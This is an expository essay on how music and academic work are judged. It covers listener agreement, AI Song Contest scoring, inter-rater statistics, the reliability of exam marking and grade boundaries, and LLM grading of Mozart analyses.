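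An examiner's marks will vary however fully the task describes his preferences, so the task can refer to his average mark instead, much as Chollet defines skill as an average over many evaluations. If his marks vary randomly with a standard deviation of 0.5, the average of four independent marks has a standard deviation of 0.25. Marks from repeated hearings aren't fully independent, though, because the examiner remembers the piece and may come to like it more. A careful brief would say whether it means his first impression or his settled opinion.

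### Composing to a set brief

British exam boards set tasks of this kind. AQA's *Non-exam assessment (NEA)* covers composing for the music A-level, which pupils take at about 18. Each candidate writes one piece to a set brief and one free piece, worth 25 marks each. Candidates choose from seven briefs, which may start from a poem, a photograph, a film or some notation. One brief is for chorales (four-part hymn settings) and has its own marking criteria. The other six use the same criteria as the free piece, plus one line in each mark band about how well the candidate has used the brief.

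AQA's brief therefore adds one consideration to AQA's existing list. The top band also requires technical control, a commanding structure, a convincing style, and musical elements used "with flair and imagination". The grid does not define flair. The free piece has an intended audience too, since candidates must submit a note of about 150 words on their intentions, including the audience or occasion.

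WJEC's *GCSE Music Sample Assessment Materials* (2024) give the brief more weight. Pupils in Wales write one piece to a set brief and one to their own brief, which must specify an occasion, audience or context. In one sample brief, the music is for an annual World Music Festival in Dolgellau. Assessors give up to 12 marks each for creativity, use of musical elements and devices, and the outcome of the brief. These criteria match originality, craft and fit only roughly, but if we treat them as the same, the weights are equal and A and B tie.

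The festival audience has no say in the mark. Assessors judge for themselves whether the music suits the occasion, and they also apply criteria the audience might not share. Eduqas (2026), an exam board for schools in England, tells teachers that GCSE candidates may write film music but may submit only the audio, so the music must succeed on its own. A film director, though, might prefer music that is dull by itself but works well under dialogue.

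Pearson's *Examiners’ Report* (2025) on A-level composing describes a similar case. Over four fifths of candidates wrote their main piece to a brief of their own, choosing the style, audience and occasion. Examiners found it much easier to judge a piece accurately when the candidate's intentions were clear, and one complained that vague briefs led to vague music. The report describes its evidence as anecdotal. But pieces with a deliberately narrow emotional range struggled to reach the higher levels for expressive control, because that marking grid rewards contrast. A lullaby that stays calm throughout could suit a baby and still lose marks. The observer who decides the mark is an examiner applying Pearson's grids, and the audience in the brief is only one consideration. But candidates can read the grids beforehand, and Pearson recommends consulting them from the planning stage onwards.

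Pearson's chorale exercise shows that specifying a style closely can remove much of the disagreement about how to judge an answer, while still allowing more than one right answer. Candidates add three lower voices to a given tune in the style of J. S. Bach, and some of the rules are mechanical. For example, no two voices should move in parallel fifths or octaves, which means checking six pairs of voices at every change of chord. Yet for each tune Pearson published two different settings that might both have earned full marks, and stressed that others were possible. One phrase could end in C major or move to F major.

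### Who chooses the observer

An obvious objection is that writing the observer into the task only moves the dispute from which piece is better to whose preferences belong in the brief. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) makes a similar complaint about definitions of artificial general intelligence that require a system to match people across a wide range of tasks. It argues that performance on a set of tasks is only as general as the set, and that whoever claims generality chooses the set and can enlarge or narrow it afterwards. Similarly, a composer whose piece bores listener 1 can claim afterwards that it was meant for listener 2.

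A competition can prevent this by fixing the observer before anyone starts composing, without letting the composers choose. It may still pick the wrong observer. For a private commission, the right one is usually the client, who is paying and will have to listen to the result. A national prize for the best new piece has no such client. Writing "craft counts for half" into its rules would give the organisers' taste more authority, but it would still be their taste. The objection succeeds there, although composers would at least know how they would be judged.

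### A narrower task

Pleasing listener 1 is also a smaller achievement than composing well. Chollet argues that unlimited training data lets developers "buy" as much skill at a particular task as they like. A developer who had listener 1's ratings of 100,000 pieces might train a system that reliably pleased her and bored everyone else. Pearson's chorale exercise has a milder form of the problem, since someone can imitate Bach very well without having any original ideas. Pearson's *A Level Music (2016)* gives the exercise 20 marks and the candidate's main composition 40.

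Chollet accepts that skill at a specified task is the right measure when that task is all one wants. If the system only has to fill listener 1's playlist, it doesn't matter whether it could please listener 2. To support a broader claim, a developer could leave the observer unspecified until the test begins. The system would receive a description of a listener it had never encountered, write a piece for them, and then do the same for many others. This test is closer to the work of a composer who takes on new clients, and training on one person's ratings wouldn't be enough to pass it.

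### Preferences that form on hearing

A listener may love the bar of silence before the final chord without ever having thought to ask for one. This is a serious problem for a written description, because she can't put into the brief a preference she doesn't yet have. The function s(x, o) avoids this problem because it requires only that she would react to the piece in some way.

Showing the client some music first can help. Arabzadeh and colleagues cite earlier research showing that people who compare two AI systems side by side can come up with criteria to explain their preference, such as that one moves more naturally. Their program, AgentEval, imitates this. A language model reads a description of the task and some successful and failed attempts, then proposes criteria. A second model rates new attempts on each one. They tested it on maths problems and simulated household chores, where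 success is clearly defined, so the results are weak evidence about music. Still, a client could use the same method by listening to two rough drafts, explaining why she prefers one, and revising her brief before the composer goes further.

Writing the listener into the task is harder when the music changes her. Suppose she rates a piece 4 on first hearing and 8 on the tenth. A brief for "a piece she would rate at least 7" is then ambiguous unless it specifies which hearing counts. A composer writing for a single performance should aim for a high rating on the first hearing, but one writing for a record that she will play for years has reason to aim for a high rating on the tenth. A client who wants music to change her taste can request that, but she can't describe in advance the taste she will end up with.

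### An audience of many

Most briefs name an audience, whose members have different tastes. Suppose 60 people in a concert audience share listener 1's preferences and 40 share listener 2's. B wins on average score, 7.05 to 7.00, but A wins if everyone votes, 60 to 40. If the organiser wants to avoid disappointing anyone badly, B wins because its lowest score is 6.75 and A's is 6.25.

All three rules use the same complete description of the audience. From Choi's specified population, the composer would learn how many people prefer each piece, but not whether to please the majority or raise the average. Somebody has to supply that rule, as Barack and Jaegle say of comparing agents across tasks, and by Arrow's theorem no rule for merging rankings meets every reasonable condition.

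The organiser can still choose a rule and put it in the brief. If the rule is "at least half the audience should prefer it to the other entry", A wins, and listener 2's friends can check the count even though they voted for B. The Dolgellau festival's brief has no such rule, so each assessor has to decide which members of the imagined audience to please.

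## How far listeners and judges agree about music

In most studies, two listeners agree only slightly better than chance about which music they like. Yet the average of a few dozen ratings changes little when a different group of listeners gives them. Critics of a single number can cite the first finding and defenders the second, but the two are compatible, because averaging many ratings cancels out much of the difference between individuals and leaves the small part of taste that listeners share.

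### The parts of a rating

We can split a listener's rating of a piece as follows:

rating = overall average + appeal of the piece − severity of the listener + her particular taste for the piece + noise.

Suppose the average rating in a collection is 6, and a strict listener gives one waltz an 8. Her rating is the average plus 1 because people generally like the piece, minus 0.5 because she is strict, plus 1 because she especially likes waltzes, and plus 0.5 because she is in a good mood that day.

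If everyone rates every piece, severity can't change the ranking, because a strict listener lowers all the pieces equally. Taste and noise can change it, and nobody can tell them apart from a single rating. A second rating from the same listener helps, because a dislike of waltzes will last until next week but a good mood may not. *Private and Shared Taste in Art and Face Appreciation* applies this idea to pictures, which people rated in two sessions. A statistical model estimated how much of the variation came from the judge, the picture, the session and each pairing of these. The pairing of judge and picture captures private taste.

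Now let the pieces' appeal have a variance of 1, and let taste and noise together have a variance of 3. The reliability of an average over n listeners is

1 / (1 + 3/n).

One listener's rating has a reliability of 0.25, and the average of twelve listeners' ratings has a reliability of 0.80. The last column below gives the chance that two separate panels of the same size would put two randomly chosen pieces in the same order, assuming all the parts are normally distributed.

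| Listeners per panel | Reliability of the average | Two panels agree on a pair |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 58% |
| 3 | 0.50 | 67% |
| 12 | 0.80 | 80% |
| 27 | 0.90 | 86% |

Two individual listeners put a pair of pieces in the same order barely more often than the 50% expected by chance. Adding listeners makes the average rating steadier but doesn't make any two listeners more alike. Even an exact measure of each piece's general appeal would predict which of two pieces a listener rated higher only two times in three.

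*Intense Beauty Requires Intense Pleasure* shows the same contrast with photographs. Two individual raters' beauty ratings correlated at only about 0.40, but when the researchers split the raters into random halves, the halves' average ratings correlated at 0.976. Averaging about 60 raters in each half would be enough to raise the correlation that much.

Reliability also depends on which pieces are in the collection. If a first round removes the weak entries and reduces the variance in appeal from 1 to 0.25, the same twelve listeners' average has a reliability of only 0.50. The listeners judge as well as before, but the remaining pieces are harder to tell apart because they are closer in appeal.

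Large differences are much easier to detect. Schreiber, Sander and colleagues (2024), in *The Creative Performance of the AI Agents ChatGPT and Google Magenta*, had 71 people rate continuations of a melody. Music students wrote some of the continuations, and two programs that are now long out of date generated the rest. The students' continuations scored more than 1.5 standard deviations higher on all four questions, which asked whether a melody was convincing, logical, interesting and likeable. The raters' musical experience made no detectable difference, but this is a weak test of expertise because about three quarters of the raters had at least six years of training.

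### Shared and private taste in music

For *Appreciation of singing and speaking voices is highly idiosyncratic* (2024), Bruder, Frieler and Larrouy-Maestri recorded 22 trained female singers performing the same melodies as a lullaby, a pop song and an opera aria, and speaking the words in two styles. In two sessions, 62 people rated how much they liked each recording. Listeners agreed about equally on lullabies and opera, and less on pop. The researchers had expected the most agreement on lullabies, which occur in every culture, and the least on opera.

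Private taste accounted for about 61% of the stable differences in liking for lullabies and opera, and 74% for pop. Listeners also weren't very consistent, as their first and second ratings correlated at about 0.49. If that figure holds for pop, roughly half the variation in pop ratings was noise, over a third was private taste and only about an eighth was shared taste. It would then take about 27 listeners for the average rating to reach a reliability of 0.80.

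Listeners didn't consistently prefer the same singers across the five styles. Their average preferences scored 0.52 on a measure where 1 would mean they were identical in every style. A single score for each singer would therefore not show that some suit lullabies better than arias.

In an earlier study by the same group, listeners agreed little about which pop singing they liked. Krippendorff's alpha was only 0.16, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. But the average ratings of German and American listeners were highly correlated. *Perceptual (but not acoustic) features predict singing voice preferences*, a post about that study, reports that measurements of the sound itself predicted liking poorly, while listeners' own descriptions, such as how in tune or how breathy a voice seemed to them, explained 43% of the variance. So some people who disagree about a voice may be hearing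 it differently, even if they agree about what makes a voice good.

Researchers have begun to study much smaller musical units in the same way. Frank and Harrison (2026), in *Modeling individual differences in chord pleasantness judgments*, had 106 people rate chords and used one technique to separate their preferences from noise in the ratings. A second technique looks for the main ways listeners' preferences differ. A composer could learn more from this than from an agreement figure, because weak overall agreement might come from two groups with opposite tastes or from 106 people whose tastes have nothing in common.

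Averages can also hide disagreement about what music suggests. *Cross-cultural evaluation of taste-sound correspondences in AI-generated music* (2026) reports how listeners in Japan, Argentina and Italy rated AI-generated music as salty, sweet, bitter or sour on a scale from 1 to 5. Alpha measures agreement by comparing the gaps between people's ratings of the same song with the gaps expected if the ratings had nothing to do with the song. It was 0.15 in Japan, 0.19 in Argentina and 0.10 in Italy. Italy had the lowest alpha even though its listeners' ratings were the closest together, about 1.07 points apart on average compared with 1.16 in Japan. People who give similar ratings to everything will be close together whether or not they hear the same thing in a particular song.

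### Five experts and a low kappa

When judges choose between categories instead of giving ratings, researchers often use Fleiss' kappa, which makes a similar correction for chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Observed agreement is the proportion of pairs of judges who gave the same answer about the same item. Chance agreement is the proportion expected to match if judges gave each answer at its overall rate, regardless of the item.

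*Verifier-Guided Twelve-Tone Composition* (Dai, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) shows how misleading the result can be. In twelve-tone music, the composer puts the twelve notes of the chromatic scale in a fixed order and derives the melody and harmony from it. The researchers built a program that checks a language model's notes against the rules and repairs or drops those that break them. For each of eight tasks, they paired the program's musical score with one the language model had written unaided and with one from each of two reduced versions of the program, making 24 pairs. Five composers and theorists, who didn't know which score was which, had to choose one from each pair on five questions.

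Here are the 40 votes on each question for the eight pairs that set the full program against the unaided model.

| Question | Full program | Unaided model |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the brief | 34 | 6 |
| Seems to obey the twelve-tone rules | 34 | 6 |
| Style | 28 | 12 |
| Coherence | 33 | 7 |
| Overall | 36 | 4 |

The experts clearly preferred the program's scores. The margin was smallest on style, the question that seems to depend most on taste. But agreement on these questions was about what chance would give, with kappa ranging from −0.13 to 0.03.

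This can happen because 90% of the votes are on one side, so the judges would agree 82% of the time by chance (0.9² + 0.1²). To score well, they have to agree more often than that, which depends entirely on how the four dissenting votes are distributed.

| Dissenting votes | Observed agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| One on each of four pairs | 80% | −0.11 |
| Two on one pair, one on each of two others | 82.5% | 0.03 |
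| All four on the same pair | 95% | 0.72 |

Every row has the same total, 36 to 4, but only the first two rows are consistent with the published range. Kappa here measures whether the experts agreed on which pairs were exceptions to their general preference, and there were very few exceptions.

Relabelling the same votes can also change kappa. Suppose the researchers had recorded whether each expert chose sheet A or sheet B, and the program's score was sheet A in half the pairs. Chance agreement would then be about 50%, and kappa in the first row would rise from −0.11 to 0.60.

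That defence doesn't work for the comparisons with the reduced versions. Against the version without the written advice on composing, the full program won the overall vote by only 22 to 18, so chance agreement is about 50%. Kappa never exceeded 0.20 in any comparison, and on this vote a kappa of 0.20 would mean that two experts agreed about 60% of the time. The low kappa here reflects real disagreement, and the small majority is little evidence that the advice improved the music.

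Even the clear result, the 90% overall preference, comes from five experts and eight tasks. Dai and colleagues put its 95% interval at 80% to 97.5%, after allowing for votes on the same task being related. Across all five questions, one expert chose the program's score 60% of the time and another chose it every time.

Listeners can agree reasonably well when the question is narrower. *On the Human and Computer Alignment of Attribute-Based Music Matches* (2026) asked people to judge musical matches separately by features such as melody, harmony and timbre. Agreement was above 85% for melody (kappa about 0.60) and lower for harmony and timbre. For one set of AI-generated samples, kappa was at most 0.19, and the most common answer was that neither option matched. Listeners answer even factual-sounding questions inconsistently when the music gives them little to judge by.

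### The AI Song Contest

A public competition tests these methods on a larger scale. In 2020 the Dutch broadcaster VPRO ran a contest for Eurovision-style songs written with the help of AI. *‘We are Not Groupies⋯ We are Band Aids’*, by Burgoyne and Koops, analyses the results for all thirteen entries. Over a month, 3,826 people from 70 countries cast 12,416 votes, each consisting of one person's complete set of ratings for one song.

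The public rated each song from 0 to 3 on originality, the song itself, lyrics and "Eurovision-ness". A jury of three researchers in music and AI gave up to 6 points for effective and creative use of AI, and up to 2 each for expanding creativity, furthering understanding, and diversity and collaboration. The jurors also read an account of how each team had worked, and met to discuss the entries before scoring. The public and the jury could each give a song up to 12 points, and the final result was the public's average plus the jury's.

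| Song | Public | Jury | Final place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beautiful the World | 9.8 | 10 | 1 |
| I'll Marry You Punk Come | 7.4 | 12 | 2 |
| I Write a Song | 8.8 | 5 | 5 |
| Princess | 8.1 | 4 | 7 |

The jury's favourite, "I'll Marry You Punk Come", came sixth with the public. Across all thirteen songs, the jury's and the public's scores correlate at about 0.55. Not all of the gap can be attributed to a difference between expert and popular taste, since a juror could admire a team's use of AI and dislike the song. By the effective-weight formula, the jury's scores account for 63% of the variance in the totals, despite the equal split between jury and public.

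Two thirds of voters rated only one song and so made no comparison. Of these voters, 69% gave their song a perfect score, whereas only 8% of votes from people who rated more than one song were perfect. About 46% of all voters therefore gave one song a perfect score and rated no others, which Burgoyne and Koops call behaving like a "groupie". People who voted only once cast 45% of the votes for the winning song but 2% of those for the song that came last.

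To separate the songs from the voters, Burgoyne and Koops used models that go back to the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch. For a voter hesitating between two neighbouring scores on one question, the model they preferred assumes that

log-odds of giving the higher score = quality of the song − difficulty of that step − severity of the voter.

Suppose a song's quality is 1 above the difficulty of the step from 2 to 3. A lenient voter with a severity of −1 has log-odds of 2 of choosing 3 over 2, which is a probability of 88%. A strict voter with a severity of 1 has log-odds of 0, so he is equally likely to choose either. A groupie gets a very low severity, so her perfect score is weak evidence of the song's quality.

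They tried eight versions of the model. Some added a probability that a rating was a 3 regardless of quality, to allow for the groupies. The version that best predicted ratings of songs it hadn't seen didn't need this addition. The second-best version needed it but had only 2% as many parameters, because it had no separate severity for each voter, so it might suit a larger contest.

The standard deviation of voters' severity was about twice that of song quality, although the groupies account for part of that spread. A rating could therefore depend more on the voter than on the song. After adjusting for severity, the model ranked the songs in nearly the same order as the official ranking, with a correlation of 0.97. Removing the 1,805 people who gave only perfect scores or only zeros barely changed the estimates of song quality.

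Burgoyne and Koops put the overall reliability of the song estimates at 0.90, which they call excellent. That was high enough to sort the songs into three or four levels, but not to identify the best one, because the top three or four were statistically indistinguishable. The winner's estimate was 66 and the runner-up's was 64. The winner's own reliability of 0.83 implies an error of about 4 points, twice its lead.

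The 0.90 also doesn't measure how similar the voters' tastes were. Rasch models deliberately leave out any interaction between voter and song, on the principle that a measurement of the song shouldn't depend on who measures it. The model therefore treats a voter's fondness for punk as noise, which averages out with enough voters. Burgoyne and Koops say they didn't try to settle what "quality" meant in the contest. When the jury and the voters disagreed about "I'll Marry You Punk Come", the model gave it a score roughly midway between their opinions. That score is a fair summary of the contest's rules, but it doesn't represent the opinion of either the jury or the public.

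### Correcting for strict and lenient jurors

In 2021 the AI Song Contest asked the public how much they liked each song, how original it was and whether they would recommend it to a friend. The organisers also published unofficial adjusted scores, which estimated what each song would have received if every voter had rated every song. The adjusted scores agreed better with the jury's than the raw ones did, but the jury and the public still had different favourites.

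By 2024 the organisers were correcting the jurors' official scores too. AI Song Contest's *Jury and Evaluation* (2024) explains that at least three jurors independently scored each of the 33 semi-finalists, but no juror had to score them all. The organisers then raised the scores of jurors who systematically scored low and reduced those of jurors who systematically scored high.

Suppose one juror's scores average 5, another's average 7, and the average over all jurors is 6. A simple correction adds 1 to each of the first juror's scores and subtracts 1 from each of the second's. This is fair if both heard equally good songs, but if the first juror heard the ten worst entries, it unfairly raises those songs' scores. Distinguishing a strict juror from a weak batch requires some songs that both jurors scored, or a chain of other jurors who connect them through shared songs.

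Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2025), in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, stress this need for overlap. They applied a Rasch-type model to 15 people's ratings of mostly computer-written news summaries. Some raters were consistently harsh and others consistently lenient. One tended to stay in the middle of the scale, which a correction for severity alone wouldn't fix. Adjusting the ratings changed the order of the summarising systems, so a developer relying on the raw averages might have picked a different one.

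Correcting for how severely each listener marks cannot make listeners 1 and 2 from the running example agree. Over pieces A, B and C, listener 1's scores average 6.42 and listener 2's average 6.17. Moving both listeners to the common average changes each score by only about an eighth of a mark, and listener 1 still prefers A while listener 2 still prefers B.

### When everyone makes the same mistake

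The formula for averages assumes that the noise in each listener's ratings is independent. If something unrelated to the music shifts all the judges' ratings in the same direction, adding more judges doesn't cancel it, and they will appear to agree more.

The order of performance can affect judges' results. Courtin, Gohard and Laruelle (2025) describe the Queen Elisabeth Competition in Belgium as among the most prestigious and demanding in the world. It draws lots to decide when each musician plays, so the order has nothing to do with ability. But *Expert opinion and compensation* (Ginsburgh and Van Ours, 2003) found that the order correlated with the results over eleven piano competitions. The economist Tim Barmby says in the University of Aberdeen's *Play it again Sam?* that pianists who play earlier are less likely to win. *Order effects in the results of song contests* (Antipov and Pokryshevskaya,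 2017) found that running order also influenced the expert judges of the New Wave pop contest, with weaker evidence for Eurovision.

Suppose the order of performance adds a variance of 0.25 to the earlier example with twelve judges. The reliability calculated from their agreement rises from 0.80 to 0.83, because the judges all heard the pianists in the same order. But the share of the variance in their average score that comes from the playing falls from 0.80 to 0.67. Detecting this requires data from many competitions with a random order, not just the score sheets of one.

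The psychologist Teresa Amabile's consensual assessment technique, published in 1982, avoids the problem when the judges can work from scores or recordings. People who know the field independently rate a set of works relative to one another, and each judge sees the works in a different random order. Order effects then differ from judge to judge and average out. Amabile gives the judges no definition of creativity and doesn't train them to agree. She defines a work as creative to the extent that suitable observers independently agree that it is.

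The method therefore depends on agreement between judges, so it matters how researchers measure it. They usually report the reliability of the panel's average rating, and many treat 0.70 as good enough. A panel of ten reaches 0.71 when any two judges' ratings correlate at only 0.2, so it can meet that threshold even though its members mostly disagree about which songs are creative. The average is still useful for comparing, say, songs written under two different conditions, but it is a weak basis for telling one composer that her song isn't creative.

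Independent judgements are harder to get outside a study, because people usually know what others like. In 2006, the sociologists Matthew Salganik and Duncan Watts and the mathematician Peter Dodds tested how this knowledge affects people's choices, using a website called Music Lab. More than 14,000 visitors could listen to 48 songs by little-known bands, rate them and download any they wanted. Some visitors saw only the names of the songs and bands. The researchers randomly assigned the others to eight separate "worlds", where they could also see how often earlier visitors to the same world had downloaded each song.

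The charts in the eight worlds differed more than they would have if popularity depended only on appeal, and they diverged further when the site listed the songs in order of downloads. Popular songs also took a larger share of the downloads in these worlds than among visitors who chose independently. "Lockdown" by 52metro ranked 26th with the independent visitors, but first in one world and 40th in another. The songs that the independent visitors liked best rarely did badly, and the ones they liked least rarely did well, but the songs in between could rank almost anywhere.

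## How much an academic mark tells

A national exam has too many candidates for every examiner to mark every essay, whereas every juror in a song contest can hear every song. Usually only one examiner marks a given essay, so the mark depends partly on who that is. Researchers have been estimating the size of this effect since the 1880s. Chance has a large effect on the mark for one essay and a much smaller effect on a total over many papers, but even a small effect can change the grade of a candidate near a boundary.

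### Twenty-eight examiners and one Latin prose

The economist Francis Edgeworth published the earliest known study of examiners' marks in 1888. He compared examiners to people measuring the same object, whose readings scatter around an average in a regular way. In *Problems in Probabilities* (1890), he describes testing this comparison by asking 96 people to guess his weight. Their average guess, 10 stone 11 pounds, was exactly right. He also asked 80 people how many five-pound notes weigh as much as a gold sovereign. The middle answer was about 50, but the correct answer was 6.

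Edgeworth sometimes used "true mark" to mean the average mark that an unlimited number of equally competent examiners would give a piece of work. The banknote example shows a weakness in this definition, because a crowd can be badly wrong in one direction. Anyone can check the weight of the banknotes on scales, but an essay's mark can only be checked against the marks of more examiners.

When 28 highly competent examiners marked the same piece of Latin prose, the typical difference between two of their marks was 20% of the average mark. (Edgeworth calculated this by squaring the differences, averaging them and taking the square root.) The figure was 15% for school papers in geometry and history, and 30% for 400 English compositions that two examiners both marked. One of these two examiners was stricter by about 20 marks, on an average mark of 227, but allowing for that only reduces the 30%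 to 28%, because most of their disagreement was about particular compositions.

These differences partly cancel when a candidate sits several papers. If two sets of examiners typically differ by 15% on each of ten equally weighted papers, their totals typically differ by only 15/√10, or 4.7%. Edgeworth used that 15%, the lowest figure he had observed, to study a civil service exam in which 171 candidates competed for 50 clerkships. He estimated that different examiners would have replaced about seven of the 50 winners. Only 17 of the 50 had scored high enough that their chance of losing their place was about 1 in 100 or less.

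### One paper, a hundred teachers

In 1912 and 1913 the American researchers Daniel Starch and Edward Elliott had large numbers of high school teachers mark the same exam papers out of 100. *A Century of Grading Research* (Brookhart, Guskey and colleagues, 2016) gives the spread of the marks as a "probable error", the distance from the average within which about half of them fall.

| Paper | Teachers | Probable error |
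|---|---|---|
| English, first paper | 142 | 4.0 |
| English, second paper | 142 | 4.8 |
| Geometry | 138 | 7.5 |
| History | 122 | 7.7 |

The highest and lowest marks for each English paper were 30 to 40 points apart. The teachers disagreed even more about geometry. A proof may be right or wrong, but a teacher still has to decide how many points to take off for a missing step. Starch and Elliott concluded that the examiner and the method of examining mattered more than the subject.

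Starch also tried to separate the causes, using ten instructors who each marked ten first-year English exams. The total probable error was 5.4 points. He attributed 2.2 points to instructors' inability to tell work of similar quality apart, 2.1 to the different weights they gave to content, form and other elements, and only 1.0 to differences in overall strictness. A brief that states the weights could reduce the 2.1 points.

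Wide ranges still turn up a century later. Brimi's *Reliability of Grading High School Work in English* reports marks from 50 to 96 for a single student paper, given by 73 teachers who had all been trained in assessing writing. A range makes typical disagreement look worse than it is, though, because it depends only on the highest and lowest marks and tends to grow as more teachers take part.

A single paper also can't show whether teachers would put candidates in the same order. In a study from 1930, 25 English teachers marked the same 25 exams, and the median correlation between one teacher's marks and the average marks was 0.917. For algebra it was 0.946. Teachers can agree this well about the order while disagreeing about what mark out of 100 a given paper deserves, and passing or failing depends on that mark. When 30 English teachers marked five compositions twice, two months apart,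 a fifth of the compositions moved from pass to fail or from fail to pass.

Starch's remedy was a coarser scale. When 12 teachers had to sort 24 compositions into five categories, with most in the middle and few at the ends, the average variation fell from 4.2 points to 2.8. His studies helped move American schools from percentages to letter grades, which more than 80% had adopted by the 1940s.

### Mathematics and essays in England

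Ofqual, the regulator of school exams in England, can use far more data because examiners now mark many papers on screen. Exam boards mix answers that senior examiners have already marked into each examiner's queue, typically about one in twenty, without saying which they are. *Marking consistency metrics* (Rhead, Black and Pinot de Moira, 2018) used some 16 million of these checks to estimate how often a candidate receives the "definitive" grade, the one that the senior examiners' marks would produce.

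The probability of a candidate getting the definitive grade ranged from 96% for a mathematics qualification to 52% for one in English language and literature. *1 school exam grade in 4 is wrong. Does this matter?*, an article from the higher education think tank HEPI, gives figures of about 74% for economics and 56% for history. In every qualification, though, more than 95% of candidates would get either the definitive grade or one next to it. Ofqual (2019) points out that the probability was generally lower in subjects where essays make up more of the exam.

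Music was not among the 19 subjects in the data, and the calculation leaves out any qualification that schools partly mark themselves. Judging a composition is more like judging an English essay than checking algebra, so the lower figures are probably the better guide to music marking.

HEPI's title calls a grade wrong if it differs from the definitive one. That is fair when an examiner overlooks a correct line of working. But if two experienced examiners have good reasons for giving an essay 17 and 19, the senior examiner's mark prevails because of her position, and the other mark isn't a mistake. Rhead and colleagues accept that an answer can have more than one legitimate mark, and say that counting them all would raise the probabilities. The boards record only one mark for each answer, so nobody can calculate the size of the increase.

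The boards also choose the test answers, and easy ones would make the marking look better than it is. When Ofqual had markers all mark the same 100 complete scripts, the marks varied slightly more than the monitoring data had suggested. Neither study measured whether a candidate would have done as well with different questions. Brookhart and colleagues note that Edgeworth listed this as a separate source of error in 1888.

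Some boards also have two examiners independently mark a random sample of long answers. In one version of this check, the candidate keeps the higher mark unless the two are far apart. If examiners' marks for an essay have a standard deviation of 2, the higher of two marks is on average 1.1 above a single mark, so a candidate can gain about a mark just because her essay was in the sample.

### The cost of a boundary

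A grade boundary turns small differences in marks into large differences in results. Suppose that marking errors follow a normal distribution with a standard error of 3 marks. A candidate whose true mark is d marks above the boundary then falls below it with probability

Φ(−d/3),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

| Marks above the boundary | Chance of falling below it |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
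| 1 | 37% |
| 3 | 16% |
| 6 | 2% |

A candidate whose true mark is 1 above the grade boundary misses the grade 37% of the time, and one whose true mark is 1 below it gets the grade equally often. Tes, an education magazine, points out about the Ofqual figures that some pupils who should have got a 4 in an exam will get a 3, and vice versa.

The width of the grades also matters. If the standard error stays the same and true marks are spread evenly across a grade, 76% of candidates get the right grade when it is 10 marks wide, but only 55% do when it is 5 marks wide. Rhead and colleagues warn that an exam that fails to spread candidates out will have narrow grades, so small marking differences will change more results. The gap between history and mathematics may therefore reflect the design of the exams as well as the difficulty of marking essays.

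One remedy is to widen the grades, as Starch proposed. With grades 20 marks wide, 88% of candidates get the right grade. But two candidates nearly 20 marks apart can receive the same grade, and falling on the wrong side of a boundary does more harm because the next grade down covers much weaker work.

Ofqual has also mentioned the possibility of reporting a score with a range around it. With a standard error of 3, a mark of 69 would have a 95% range of roughly 63 to 75. If the boundary for an A is 70, a university would learn more from that score and range than from a B. But a university with 50 places still needs a cutoff, and marking errors will still decide which applicants near it get in.

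### Marking an analysis of Mozart

In *Comparative Validation of GPT-4o-mini and Teacher Mean Scores for Automated Scoring*, Lin, Jin and Min (2026) collected 300 written answers from undergraduates at a Chinese university, who had to analyse the harmony and form of a movement from Mozart's Piano Sonata in D major, K. 284. Three music theory teachers independently scored every answer from 1 to 5 on harmony, form, reasoning and terminology, for a total between 4 and 20. The researchers used the teachers' average score as the standard.

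They then had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, mark the same answers with three methods. In the first, the model saw some marked examples and reasoned step by step. In the second, it received reference material on music. In the third, it combined five attempts into one score. The researchers ran each method three times and took the median.

| Method | Agreement with teachers | Agreement between runs | Average bias | Typical error | Typical error without the bias |
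|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marked examples | 0.66 | 0.97 | −1.7 | 2.5 | 1.7 |
| Reference material | 0.54 | 0.93 | +1.8 | 2.7 | 2.0 |
| Five attempts | 0.54 | 0.99 | −0.1 | 2.7 | 2.7 |

Both agreement columns show intraclass correlations, which reach 1 only if the marks are identical. A negative bias means the model was stricter than the teachers. To get the last column, one squares the typical error, subtracts the square of the bias and takes the square root.

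Combining five attempts gave the most repeatable marks and almost no bias, but it matched the teachers' marks no better than the method with reference material did. It marked 44% of answers too high and 43% too low, so its errors cancelled out in the class average but remained in individual students' marks. The method with marked examples was too strict by 1.7 marks on average, but a teacher could add 1.7 to every total, which would make its errors the smallest of the three methods. Repeating that method wouldn't remove the strictness, because the model was about equally strict every time.

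With marked examples, agreement also varied by criterion, at about 0.80 for form and reasoning, 0.69 for harmony and 0.66 for terminology. Lin and colleagues suggest that teachers may be better than the model at telling whether a student has used a technical term correctly or just mentioned it. Marking with these examples was too strict by a fairly even amount, from 0.38 of a mark on form and reasoning to 0.53 on terminology. The method with reference material was too generous on every criterion, by 0.42 to 0.49 of a mark.

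The paper doesn't report how closely the three teachers agreed with one another, which makes the 0.66 hard to interpret. If one teacher's marks matched the others' no better than that, the model would be about as useful as another teacher. The results also come from only one task and a model that newer ones surpassed long ago.

Analysing a Mozart sonata is a more constrained task than composing a new one. The notes are already fixed, so a student who calls a plain D major chord a G major chord has made a mistake, whereas a composer could have written either chord. Analysts sometimes defend different readings of the same passage, but markers probably agree more about analyses than about new pieces, where they also have to judge originality.

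### What an average predicts

Universities and employers usually look at averages over many pieces of work. In *Grading in a Comprehensive and Balanced Assessment System*, the National Panel on the Future of Assessment Practices concedes that teachers vary widely in what they count towards a grade. But it describes grades as very reliable once schools combine them into a grade-point average, the average across a student's courses. Rhead and colleagues found a smaller version of this effect in England, where the chance of getting the definitive grade was always higher for a whole qualification than for its separate papers.

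An average can be reliable and still predict little. In 2012 the psychologists Michelle Richardson, Charles Abraham and Rod Bond published a meta-analysis, which pools the results of many studies, and found a correlation of about 0.40 between school averages and university grades. A 1996 meta-analysis by Philip Roth and colleagues found a correlation of about 0.16 between grades and later job performance, which rose to the 0.30s after statistical corrections.

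If the scores are normally distributed, a correlation of 0.40 means that the student with the higher school average also gets the higher university average in about 63% of pairs. With a correlation of 0.16, the person with the better grades is the better worker in about 55% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance.

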